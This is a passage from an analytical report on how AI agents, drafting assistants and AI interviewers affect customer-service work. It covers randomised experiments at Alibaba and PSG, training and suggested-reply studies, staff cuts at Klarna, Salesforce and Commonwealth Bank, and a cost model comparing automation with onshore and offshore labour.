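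| Chats | Change in duration | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chats, with the AI agent | −15.5% | −0.41 | +2.3 points (n.s.) |
| Other chats, workers only | −1.8% | +0.09 | +0.2 points (n.s.) |
| All chats | −3.1% | +0.06 (n.s.) | +0.3 points (n.s.) |

Standard chats became 15.5% shorter. Wang and colleagues give the reduction as 16.8%, but that is the coefficient on the logarithm of duration.

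The researchers conclude that the AI agent had little effect on resolution. For standard chats, the evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. The margin of error for repeat contacts runs from a fall of about half a percentage point to a rise of about five points. When they analysed the same data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The AI agent may therefore have left somewhat more problems unsolved than workers did.

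### Technical failures and angry customers

Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the standard chats that began with the AI agent, each to a similar chat that a worker in the control group had handled alone. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the worker's record, the customer's history and the mood of the first message. The changes in duration below are also converted from logarithms.

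| What happened | Share of chats | Change in duration | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 points (n.s.) |
| Handover for a technical reason | 44% | +21% | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.4 points (n.s.) |
| Handover because of frustration | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (n.s.) |

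The AI agent finished about a third of its chats alone, or roughly 2% of the workers' total. Handovers still saved some effort, because workers who took over exchanged between five and six rounds of messages with the customer, compared with about seven in the average chat across the study. If standard chats normally need as many rounds as others, the AI agent removed about half the messaging work on the chats it handled, or about 3% of all the work, before subtracting the time workers spent watching.

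Technical handovers went well, although they took extra time. In one example, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent checked the order, found no problem and reported that the refund had gone through. A worker then took over and found that the customer hadn't claimed a service fee. The worker refunded the difference, and the customer thanked them twice.

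When frustration triggered the handover, the worker usually joined late in the chat. Workers then sent about nine messages, compared with ten after a technical handover. A language model that scored the transcripts rated them as less proactive and less helpful in offering solutions, but about equally empathetic. Wang and colleagues interpret this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. The differences in effort are modest, though, and there may have been less left to say by then.

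The comparison also exaggerates the damage. Chats entered the frustration group because the customer became annoyed. Their matches began in a similar mood, but the researchers couldn't select only those customers who would have become annoyed with a human as well. Some of the extra repeat contacts and low ratings would have occurred without any software. Workers also chose which chats to step into unprompted, so selection affects those results too. Earlier intervention is probably better, as Wang and colleagues argue, but a convincing test would randomise the timing of the handover.

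The same selection should make chats without a handover compare well with ordinary chats, because neither the monitoring programs nor the worker had detected a problem in them. They took about half as long, and repeat contacts were about the same. But customers rated them 0.86 points lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the AI agent's communication style.

Ratings therefore moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, while resolution did not clearly change in either. A manager who looked only at ratings would keep the assistant and scrap the AI agent, whereas one who looked only at repeat contacts would see little reason to reject either and might prefer the AI agent because it saves more labour. Ratings are a poor measure of whether a problem was solved, but they still have some value because customers may take their business elsewhere after an unpleasant chat, even if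 it solved their problem.

### The chats the software didn't touch

The remaining 94% of chats also improved slightly for workers who had the AI agent, with ratings rising by 0.09 points, more than twice the average effect of the drafting assistant. Workers had as many chats open as before, but the agent was handling some of them, so fewer needed the workers' full attention. Workers switched away from each remaining chat less often and spent six seconds less in other chats. The remaining chats were so numerous that their small reduction in duration accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total time saved.

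Pay may have contributed. Taobao pays these workers per chat and multiplies the amount by a quality bonus. Wang and colleagues mention the bonus for ordinary chats, but for standard ones they describe only payment by volume, whether a worker or the AI agent answers. If the bonus didn't apply to the AI agent's chats, workers had a financial reason to focus on the others.

The benefit also depends on how the employer uses workers' spare attention. Taobao's routing program left the number of simultaneous chats unchanged. A company that wanted to cut costs would probably give each worker more chats or employ fewer workers, and the improvement in the other chats could then disappear.

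### From answering to supervising

A support agent using the drafting assistant still answers every customer and decides on every message. A worker overseeing the AI agent instead watches its conversations with customers and takes over when one seems to be going wrong. The worker then has to read quickly what the software has already said and correct it without making the customer repeat everything. If the software is right most of the time, the worker gets little practice at deciding when to interrupt.

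Employers could make some workers specialist supervisors or give everyone a mix of supervision and ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice trouble sooner, but also to lose touch with everyday cases and suffer more emotional strain. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lu says specialists would face negative emotions "all the time, and who wants that?" She recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for them. The job looks a little less bleak in the Taobao figures, where frustration triggered about 13% of takeovers and technical reasons about two-thirds. Mixed jobs spread the unpleasant cases across more people and preserve the benefit to other chats, but a worker busy with ordinary customers may notice trouble too late.

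AI assistance can also add strain. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre. The software spared them some typing and memorising, but they had to learn the system and comply with it, and it added psychological burdens. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the workers described strain that chat duration and customer ratings don't measure.

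### Offshore vendors and newer models

Taobao's workers resemble those of an offshore vendor in that they are mostly new to the job, follow written procedures and handle several chats at once. But they serve customers in their own country, so the experiments can't measure the gain from making a Philippine worker's English sound more American. That gain could make a drafting tool worth more to an offshore vendor. The experiments also covered only text chat, so they provide little evidence about phone calls.

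The pay system also limits the comparison. Workers in the second experiment were remote gig workers, and a difficult handover took time they could have spent earning from another chat. An hourly employee in Manila has no such reason to hurry an angry customer, unless a manager has set a target for handle time. Piece rates may therefore partly explain the lower effort after emotional handovers. The finding that drafting help doesn't change resolution should apply more easily to offshore vendors, because their staff also work within rules that the client sets.

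Alibaba also controlled the software, the customer records, the procedures and the workers' pay. In offshore support, the client may run the AI agent while the vendor employs the people who take over when it fails, an arrangement neither experiment tested. One experiment lasted four weeks and the other 17 days, and the researchers report no effects on hiring, headcount or earnings.

The software is more than two years old. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a model series with stronger abilities as an agent (Alibaba, 2026), and Wang and colleagues used a version of it to score the 2024 transcripts. A later model, Qwen3.8-Max, ranked first on τ³-Banking, a test of simulated customer support at a bank, with 51.3%, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A current AI agent could probably take on more than 5.8% of Taobao's enquiries and finish more than 35% of those alone, though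 test scores don't translate directly into shares of real chats. Lu's judgement that the technology for complete automation is "just not there yet" rests largely on the 2024 system. The first experiment's finding that the rate of repeat contacts didn't change may hold for longer, because a better model still can't grant a refund unless the company authorises it to.

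## Experiments on hiring, training and dividing calls between software and staff

Companies have also tried using AI to interview call-centre applicants, coach staff and decide which callers a worker speaks to. These trials and another study of suggested replies help explain why software sometimes benefits beginners most and sometimes benefits experts most.

### An AI interviewer for Philippine support jobs

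Jabarian and Henkel ran the largest of these experiments with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the outsourcing vendor Teleperformance. PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. An AI interviewer was assigned to speak by phone with 40,103 of them, and human recruiters were assigned 13,557. The other 13,396 could choose between the two.

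Human and software interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work and past jobs. The software told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a half-hour test of English and reasoning, and a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
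|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

In both groups, 82% of those who started work were still there a month later, so the last row doesn't mean that people hired after an AI interview were more likely to stay once they had started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who started work, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, and more than a quarter of them never started. The gain came earlier, from more offers and from a larger share of people starting work after accepting one (73% against 69%). Jabarian and Henkel's September 2026 revision of the paper also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

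These results imply fewer interviews for each job, not more jobs, because the number of vacancies depends on the client companies. To get 1,000 people into work at these rates, PSG would need about 17,800 applications with human interviewers and about 15,100 with the software.

The reason offers rose is less clear. The AI interviews covered a median of nine topics, against five for recruiters, so they may have given recruiters more information. But recruiters more often ended an interview early, for example because the applicant lived too far away, which saves time and loses little information. Recruiters also gave the AI interviews higher scores, 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale. They knew which interviews the software had conducted, so they may have scored those more leniently. But leniency alone should have brought in weaker workers, and neither the first month's retention nor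 the productivity result suggests that it did.

### Applicants' choices and the wait for a decision

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Its availability at any hour is a likely reason. The software also phoned applicants who hadn't responded in time to ask which interviewer they wanted, so the choice wasn't quite neutral. Those who picked the AI had slightly lower scores in English and reasoning.

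About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system failed in another 7%. In a survey, applicants found the AI interviews less natural but were about as willing to recommend the company to a friend. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

Hiring didn't get faster. Among successful applicants who had applied online, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32, but the wait between the interview and the offer decision rose from 2.58 days to 6.69. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. A recruiter can often decide right after conducting an interview, whereas a recording waits until a recruiter has time to review it. The figures measure elapsed days, not the hours recruiters spent on reviews.

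Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage market such as the Philippines, and that an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the supplier's price. At the lowest price, PSG would need 8,475 interviews to recover an assumed set-up cost of $10,000. At the highest price, it would never recover that cost. In a high-wage market, where a human interview costs $6.37, the savings would eventually cover the set-up cost at all three prices they consider. Their formula leaves out any extra time recruiters need to review an interview they didn't conduct, so it may overstate the savings from AI interviews.

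PSG automated work that was itself outsourced, since its clients pay it to find the workers who will answer their customers. It processed these applications at 26 sites in 19 Philippine cities. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes. At that length, 10,000 interviews take 1,600 hours of conversation, or 16 months of one worker's time at 100 productive hours a month. Jabarian and Henkel don't report whether PSG later employed fewer recruiters. In their survey of recruiters, 68% expected AI to have a major impact on them personally, and only 12% expected the impact to be generally positive.

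*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the evidence comes from one provider and mostly entry-level service jobs, and doesn't validate letting software select staff by itself. Jabarian became PSG's unpaid chief AI economist after the study ended. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards.

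### Better information for trainers

Software can change how people handle calls without taking part in the calls itself. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied 147 support agents at a large European asset manager, whose customers call about matters such as pensions. Most agents met one-to-one with a trainer about every two weeks. Trainers used to choose three calls to discuss, and both trainers and agents often found the selection unrepresentative.

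The new software analysed every call and recorded its topic, the time the customer spent on hold and features of the agent's speech. It sorted calls into categories the company had defined in advance, and it wasn't generative AI. Only the trainers could see the reports, and they decided what to pass on.

Trainers for two teams began using the reports in May 2023, those for two more teams in July, and those for a fifth in November. Fouarge and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the effect, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did. In their preferred estimate, average handle time fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%, which they round to 10% in their summary. Other versions of the calculation give a drop of up to 14%.

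Agents with up to four months' service cut their handle time by 17%, compared with 7% for longer-serving agents. The newer agents kept customers on hold for 19% less time, probably because they had to look things up or ask a colleague less often. The longer-serving agents cut down on filler words and hedges such as "maybe", which accounted for much of the reduction in their speaking time.

These agents had no suggested replies to copy, so the gain must have come from a change in how they worked. That makes it better evidence of learning than the software outages at the American company. But some of the change may reflect pressure, since trainers could now check every call and the company wanted average handle time below 600 seconds. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, which is some evidence that agents weren't just rushing people, but customers rated only about 7% of calls. The company didn't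 track a resolution rate, reasoning that staff eventually resolve nearly every query.

The study also covers only five teams. The company introduced the reports team by team, so an unrelated change at one site could look like an effect of the software. The margins of error account for repeated observations of the same agent but not for shocks to a whole team, so they probably overstate the estimate's precision.

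The asset manager's agents were direct employees, typically with a vocational qualification or a bachelor's degree. An offshore vendor with high turnover has a larger share of its staff in their first few months, so it might gain more from this kind of training, but it would need enough experienced trainers to use the reports.

### Suggested replies and the mood of the staff

In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, Zhang and Narayandas studied AI suggestions to support agents during live chats. Their data cover 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations at an American meal-delivery company, which introduced the tool in 2021 and randomised when each agent got it. Agents with the tool replied 22% faster and sent more messages, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The predicted reduction in reply time was about 70% for a hypothetical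 agent on their first day. Having the tool was equivalent to almost five months of experience.

An agent who replies faster but sends more messages may spend just as long on each customer, so the 22% figure for reply time can't be used directly to estimate handle time or headcount.

The recommended replies followed four basic steps: an offer to help, an apology, an acknowledgement of the customer's concern and thanks. The agents' messages improved most in empathy. The tool also helped agents work out why a customer wanted to cancel a subscription and suggest an alternative. But customers with repeat complaints, often about delivery problems, were hardly any happier, because better wording couldn't fix the deliveries. Similarly, in the first Alibaba experiment, ratings rose but repeat contacts didn't fall.

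Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, asked the company's staff to rate their mood at the end of each day. Agents who worked only in chat became happier after they got the tool, and the moods of newer and weaker agents improved most. Those who also worked by phone or email felt worse while using those channels, where they didn't have the tool. Very happy days also became less common, perhaps because agents felt less responsible for solving the customer's problem. A vendor that introduces a tool in only one channel could therefore make some of its staff less content overall.

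A larger trial could show whether live help works as well on the phone. Aksoy and Ozguzel (2025), in *Can AI Help Remote Workers?*, planned to give 250 of 500 remote call-centre agents a tool that answers their job-related questions, from August to November 2025. They split the agents by odd and even employee numbers. The planned measures include calls per hour, talk time, customer ratings, quality audits and agents' stress, but not repeat contacts. No results appear to be out as of December 2026.

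### Software first, salespeople second

Expert salespeople gained most from a chatbot's help in an older telemarketing experiment. In *When and how artificial intelligence augments employee creativity*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested a custom-built chatbot that handled the scripted first stage of a sales call and identified likely buyers. A salesperson then took over to answer the buyers' questions and persuade them to buy. They randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 salespeople, who worked either with or without the chatbot.

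Salespeople who had the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many questions outside the script and almost doubled the rate at which customers took a credit card, according to Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*. In interviews afterwards, experts said they used the harder conversations to develop new sales scripts, and their morale was higher, while beginners felt overwhelmed. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) attributes the difference to the supply of complex problems, which gave skilled staff more chances to be creative and put the others under more pressure.

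*Machines vs. Humans*, an earlier experiment with more than 6,200 customers, helps explain why a company would automate the script. On highly structured sales calls, undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot, purchase rates fell by about 80%. Few of PSG's applicants refused to continue after being told that their interviewer was automated, but people who want a job have more reason to continue than people who receive a sales call.

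The telemarketing results are now useful mainly for what they suggest about dividing work between software and staff. A current model could probably answer many of the unscripted questions that the older chatbot left to salespeople, so the work would be divided differently.

### Who gains from each way of dividing the work

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the telemarketing experiment with the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and concluded that dividing the work benefits experts, while real-time assistance benefits novices. A hypothetical call centre shows how both can happen. A beginner needs 8 minutes for an easy contact and 20 for a hard one, while an expert needs 6 and 10, and the two kinds of contact are equally common. Suggestions cut the beginner's times to 7 and 14 minutes and don't help the expert.

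| Arrangement | Beginner's average (minutes) | Expert's average (minutes) | Beginner's time relative to expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 14 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Suggestions on every contact | 10.5 | 8 | 1.31 |
| Software settles the easy contacts | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Software settles the easy contacts and gives suggestions on the hard ones | 14 | 10 | 1.40 |

Suggestions narrow the gap between the beginner and the expert because they give the beginner knowledge that the expert already has. Removing the easy contacts widens the gap because the beginner is further behind on hard contacts than on easy ones. If the beginner took twice as long as the expert on easy and hard contacts alike, removing the easy ones wouldn't change the gap.

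There is good evidence that suggestions help beginners most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this at the American software company, Zhang and Narayandas found it at the meal-delivery company, and the first Alibaba experiment also supports it. The evidence that dividing the work favours experts is much weaker and comes mainly from 40 salespeople. Alibaba's second experiment also gave software the easy chats, but these were under 6% of the total, too few to make the remaining work much harder.

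The training study is a partial exception. Its software gave no help during calls, yet beginners still gained most, so the timing of the help may matter less than whether it gives workers something they lack. This could also explain why longer-serving agents improved in that study but gained almost nothing from suggested replies at the American company. They already knew the products but may not have noticed their own habits of speech.

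Experts also need some freedom to use their skill. A good salesperson can try a new pitch, but a first-line support agent handling a difficult refund often has to apply the same rules as a beginner. Automating the easy contacts should therefore favour experts less in routine support than in sales or in technical support, where finding the fault takes knowledge.

A company that uses both kinds of software, as in the last row of the table, can still end up with a smaller gap than it started with. This depends on suggestions working well on hard contacts. None of these experiments randomised the two kinds of software together. The result also depends on how customers reach the worker. In the telemarketing experiment, salespeople took over at a planned point, but support customers often reach a human because a chatbot has failed. At the meal-delivery company, customers who got a very quick reply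 after such a failure suspected they were still talking to a bot, and a longer delay improved their mood, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Faster replies, the main benefit of the suggestions, could therefore do harm in the chats that software passes to staff.

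## Companies that replaced support workers with AI agents, and what happened next

Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank of Australia have each announced that an AI agent took over work from support staff. Klarna later hired some people again, but it also gave its software more to do. Salesforce's chief executive said he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Commonwealth Bank reversed 45 job cuts in Australia in 2025, but within a year hundreds of contractors had reportedly lost chat work that the bank's software now does. Many of them worked in South Africa, so the bank's case is the most direct evidence of offshore displacement among the three.

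### Klarna's 700 workers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched its AI agent with OpenAI in early 2024. After a month, it announced that the agent had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat contacts fell by 25% (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*).

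Klarna's count of conversations includes those that ended without a solution. The fall in repeat contacts is better evidence that the software solved problems, though it would overstate the software's performance if the software received the easier enquiries. The figure of 700 workers looks fairly cautious for 2.3 million conversations. It implies that each worker would handle about 3,300 conversations a month, which leaves less than two minutes for each one if they work 100 productive hours. Even someone handling three 11-minute chats at a time needs almost four minutes per chat, so Klarna presumably didn't treat every conversation as a full chat that a person would otherwise have handled.

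Many of the workers behind the 700 figure worked for outsourcing vendors, so their jobs could disappear without changing Klarna's own headcount. Klarna had frozen hiring and expected its customer service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300, according to Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*. The whole company shrank from about 5,000 people to 3,500 by mid-2024, largely because it didn't replace those who left, according to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a case study by a software vendor. That drop covers every department, so it is weak evidence of what happened to support jobs.

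In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had cut too many people and was hiring again for premium support. After many headlines treated this as the end of Klarna's experiment with AI, Siemiatkowski replied that the company was giving AI more customer service work, OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports. On Klarna's third-quarter earnings call that year, he said the AI did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive.

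Klarna still used both software and people for customer support in June 2026, when Miller (2026) reported in *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* that the software handled about 1.3 million enquiries a month. That is well below the 2.3 million conversations it handled in its first month, even though the number of workers it supposedly replaces has risen. Either the software now takes on longer enquiries or the two figures count different things.

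The human support work that came back also differs from the work that was lost. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Klarna has been recruiting support agents from its own customers, who already know the product and log in when demand is high, and presents human help as a service for its best customers. Someone who lost a job at one of Klarna's vendors would gain little from this hiring.

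### Salesforce's smaller support staff

Salesforce sells business software, including Agentforce, the AI agent it uses for its own customer support. In an interview published around the start of September 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". Mitchell (2025) recounts in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that the software had handled 1.5 million conversations, people had handled about as many, and satisfaction scores were nearly identical. Benioff had an interest in promoting Agentforce, and ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that he called Salesforce its "customer zero".

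The numbers are at least consistent. If total contacts stayed the same and software took half, a 44% cut in staff would leave the remaining workers about 11% more time per contact, which is plausible if the software took the easier half. But the 1.5 million is again a count of conversations, and Benioff didn't say how many problems were solved. If the software also attracted questions that nobody would have asked a person, answering those replaced no staff work.

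Conversations at Salesforce also differ greatly from those at Klarna. KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* quotes Benioff describing the previous nine months. If the 1.5 million conversations handled by people all took place in that period, 5,000 workers would have averaged only 33 a month each, about a hundredth of the rate that Klarna's figures imply. Much of Salesforce's support is presumably technical work that takes hours or days. A million conversations can therefore account for a few hundred jobs at one company and several thousand at another.

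Benioff called the change a rebalancing of headcount. His figures don't separate people Salesforce dismissed from those it moved to other jobs or those who left and weren't replaced, and it isn't clear whether the 9,000 included vendor staff. Salesforce doesn't appear to have published a newer support headcount as of December 2026. Rogelberg (2026) still cited the 4,000 figure in August, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

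### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs in Australia

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, had about 2,400 contact-centre staff when it began testing a generative AI chatbot in late 2024. In June 2025 it added a voice bot to its main enquiry line. A month later it announced 90 job cuts, and the Finance Sector Union attributed 45 of them to the voice bot. The other cuts included jobs answering customers by chat. The bank's Indian subsidiary was also doing this work and hiring for it. The bank had about 220 open frontline posts in retail banking at the time, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*.

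Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union told Information Age that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank conceded the rise, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. In August it withdrew the 45 job cuts and apologised, saying its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The workers could stay, move to another job at the bank or take the redundancy payment.

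Even if calls did fall by 2,000 a week, that was a weak reason to cut 45 jobs. The bank's contact centre handled about 50,000 calls a day, according to Microsoft, which built the new system with the bank. The drop was therefore less than 1% of the weekly total, and ordinary changes in demand could easily hide it. At ten minutes a call and 100 productive hours a month per worker, 2,000 calls a week is work for about 14 people. To be work for 45, the calls would have had to last 31 minutes each.

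The bot's role was also limited. It triaged incoming calls, according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025). Callers sent to the right queue still needed someone to answer. There is little reason to think, as some later reports implied, that the bot increased call volumes. It may have diverted 2,000 calls a week while other causes added more.

### Commonwealth Bank's contractors in South Africa

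The much larger cut came at a vendor. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that hundreds of overseas workers who supported CBA's chat service had lost their jobs. Many were contractors at a call centre near Johannesburg run by Nutun, a South African outsourcing company. Current and former Nutun workers said the software had taken over more and more of the chats while the bank reduced its contract, Brunskill reports in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*. Nutun didn't comment. The bank said it had added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centres in the previous six months.

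The Australian workers had a union and legal rights that the contractors lacked. People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* notes that duties to consult staff and pay redundancy under Australia's Fair Work Act generally don't extend to contractors. Shrinking a contract was therefore cheaper for the bank than dismissing its own employees, and it drew less attention. Two other likely reasons for the different outcome are that the software was better and that chat is easier to automate than the phone calls involved in 2025.

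The bank reported that 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". Some news reports broadened this to almost nine in ten customer conversations settled without a human, but the figure excludes phone calls and chats that didn't begin as self-service. The whole system handles more than two million conversations a month. If there are still about 50,000 calls a day, calls make up at least half of those conversations, and the AI agent settles roughly 20 to 40% of the total. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the customers in the 84.6% later phoned about the same problem.

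The bank has made many other cuts since then, but they are poor evidence about support work because technology staff were prominent in each round. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026 by late September. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other posts. The union accused it of readvertising similar technology jobs in India, which the bank denied. In November a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks to explain their job cuts. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Ed Husic, complained that the banks were "cutting Australian jobs and getting that work done offshore". At Nutun, by contrast, the bank had cut offshore support while adding some at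 home.

### Why some enquiries still need a person

At Commonwealth Bank, a central program works out what the customer wants and picks a way to respond. Simple questions go to a conversational model, questions about the bank's products get answers drawn from its public pages, and fraud disputes follow a fixed sequence of steps. If the customer's words suggest distress or vulnerability, the program passes the whole conversation to a person, who still gets summaries and suggested replies. The engineers had to move nearly 700 topics over from the old chatbot before the first launch, and the full system took almost two years.

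Much of that effort goes into giving software access to the systems that hold accounts and orders, but the authority to resolve problems matters just as much. In a reader discussion under Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'*, which quotes the Bloomberg report at length, one person says staff at a mobile operator's Indian call centre had no means of fixing his problem, while a games company's bot recovered a stolen account in minutes. These are anecdotes, but they fit the first Alibaba experiment, where better replies didn't reduce repeat contacts because the rules on refunds stayed the same. People will probably keep handling exceptions to the rules for longest, because a company that lets software grant them has to expect customers to learn what to say to get one.

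The risk of wrong answers also limits what companies let the software do, especially in banking. Commonwealth Bank's newest AI agent, Companion, can reorder a statement or troubleshoot a shop's card terminal, but it gives no financial advice or credit assistance on regulated products and makes no decisions for customers, according to CommBank (2026). A bank can be liable for bad advice whether a person or software gives it. Husic has also asked whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences.

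Phone calls are harder to automate than chat. The software has to recognise speech, work out a reply, often look something up and then speak, and a pause that nobody would notice in a chat can sound like a dropped line. In the Philippine hiring experiment, about one in eight AI phone interviews failed for technical reasons or ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine. An angry bank customer has less reason to be patient than someone who wants a job.

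Some customers will insist on a person whatever the software can do, and legislators may support them. In 2025, US senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. The bill would require companies to offer a clear way to reach a human and would reward those that keep call-centre jobs in the country (Carrier Management, 2025). The first provision would preserve some human work, but the second would encourage companies to do that work in the United States.

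τ³-Banking, a test of simulated bank support, provides a measure that doesn't come from the companies themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max ranked first on it with 51.3%. That is far below 84.6%, but both numbers can be right, because a bank decides which enquiries its AI agent attempts, while every model tested gets the same tasks. The test score is the better guide to how current software would do if a company gave it difficult cases as well.

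### Other companies' cuts and plans

Several other companies have cut support staff while automating. Microsoft's customer service workforce, a mix of employees and contractors, fell from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, one person told Bloomberg. Uber cut 10% of its customer service jobs in 2026. Hyatt dismissed 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas in 2025, though a vendor may have taken over the work. Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely pitch call-centre AI as a way to lower labour costs, although the industry publicly describes it as a way to help workers.

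There is less evidence about future plans. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, estimated that AI will affect almost half of US customer service jobs by 2030, but wrote that future job losses are impossible to determine. Information Age omitted that caveat when it reported that up to half of roles could be affected by job losses. ITPro described Commonwealth Bank in 2025 as one of many companies scrapping plans for automated support teams. The bank's cuts at Nutun a year later suggest that such reversals may be temporary.

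### What a resolution costs onshore and offshore

Whether an AI agent saves money depends on its price, on how often it fails and on what the human alternative costs. If c is the full cost of a contact that a person handles, f is the share of contacts the software fails to settle and k is the time a person then needs for a failed contact, as a multiple of the usual time, the software saves money when its price per attempt, p, satisfies:

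p < c(1 − kf)

US call-centre workers earn about $2,866 a month on average, according to figures from the job site Indeed that Rogelberg cites. The Philippine jobs that Jabarian and Henkel studied pay about $358, the midpoint of the range. At 6,000 productive minutes a month, ten minutes of work costs $4.78 in American wages and $0.60 in Philippine wages. The table gives the highest price at which the AI agent still breaks even, under two assumptions. The first is that supervisors, premises and the vendor's profit double both figures, to $9.55 and $1.20. The second is that a failed contact takes a person 20% longer than usual (k = 1.2), because the customer has to explain again and may be annoyed.

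| Contacts the AI agent fails to settle | Where a similar rate appears | Onshore, per attempt | Offshore, per attempt | Offshore, per resolved contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | nowhere | $9.55 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| 15% | Commonwealth Bank's messaging, 2026 | $7.83 | $0.98 | $1.16 |
| 50% | best score on τ³-Banking | $3.82 | $0.48 | $0.96 |
| 65% | Alibaba's AI agent, 2024 | $2.10 | $0.26 | $0.75 |

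The last column assumes outcome-based pricing, with no charge for failures. This raises the price a client can accept, but only up to $1.20, the cost of the human contact.

Suppliers charge in different ways, so there is no single market price to compare with these figures. The nearest published estimate for a conversation of similar length is Jabarian and Henkel's $1.30 to $3.03 for an AI phone interview, which typically lasted just under ten minutes. At $1.30 an attempt, with 15% failing, each AI resolution costs $1.53 before anyone deals with the failures. That is far less than $9.55 but more than $1.20. At $1.30 an attempt, an American company would still save money if the software failed on 72% of contacts, while a company that uses Philippine workers at these costs would lose money even if the software never failed.

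That protection ends quickly as prices fall. At 50 cents an attempt, the AI agent costs less than the Philippine worker if it fails on fewer than 49% of contacts, and at 25 cents it can fail on almost two-thirds. Chat should reach those prices before phone calls because the software doesn't have to process speech. Low wages would still slow automation because they leave less to save. At 50 cents and a 15% failure rate, a client with a million contacts a year would save $7.3 million by replacing onshore workers but only about $480,000 by replacing offshore ones, which might not pay for the engineers who connect the software to its systems.

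The weakest assumption here is that the vendor charges twice the wage. One person told Bloomberg that the changes to Commonwealth Bank's chat service would save tens of millions of dollars a year. Even if the savings are only $20 million and the bank cut nearly a thousand jobs, it saves at least $20,000 a year per job, or less in US dollars if the source meant Australian dollars. The Philippine worker in the table costs the client about $8,600. Klarna expected $40 million in extra profit in 2024 from replacing 700 workers, or about $57,000 each. Some of these savings may have come from other changes, and some of Klarna's workers were probably in expensive countries.

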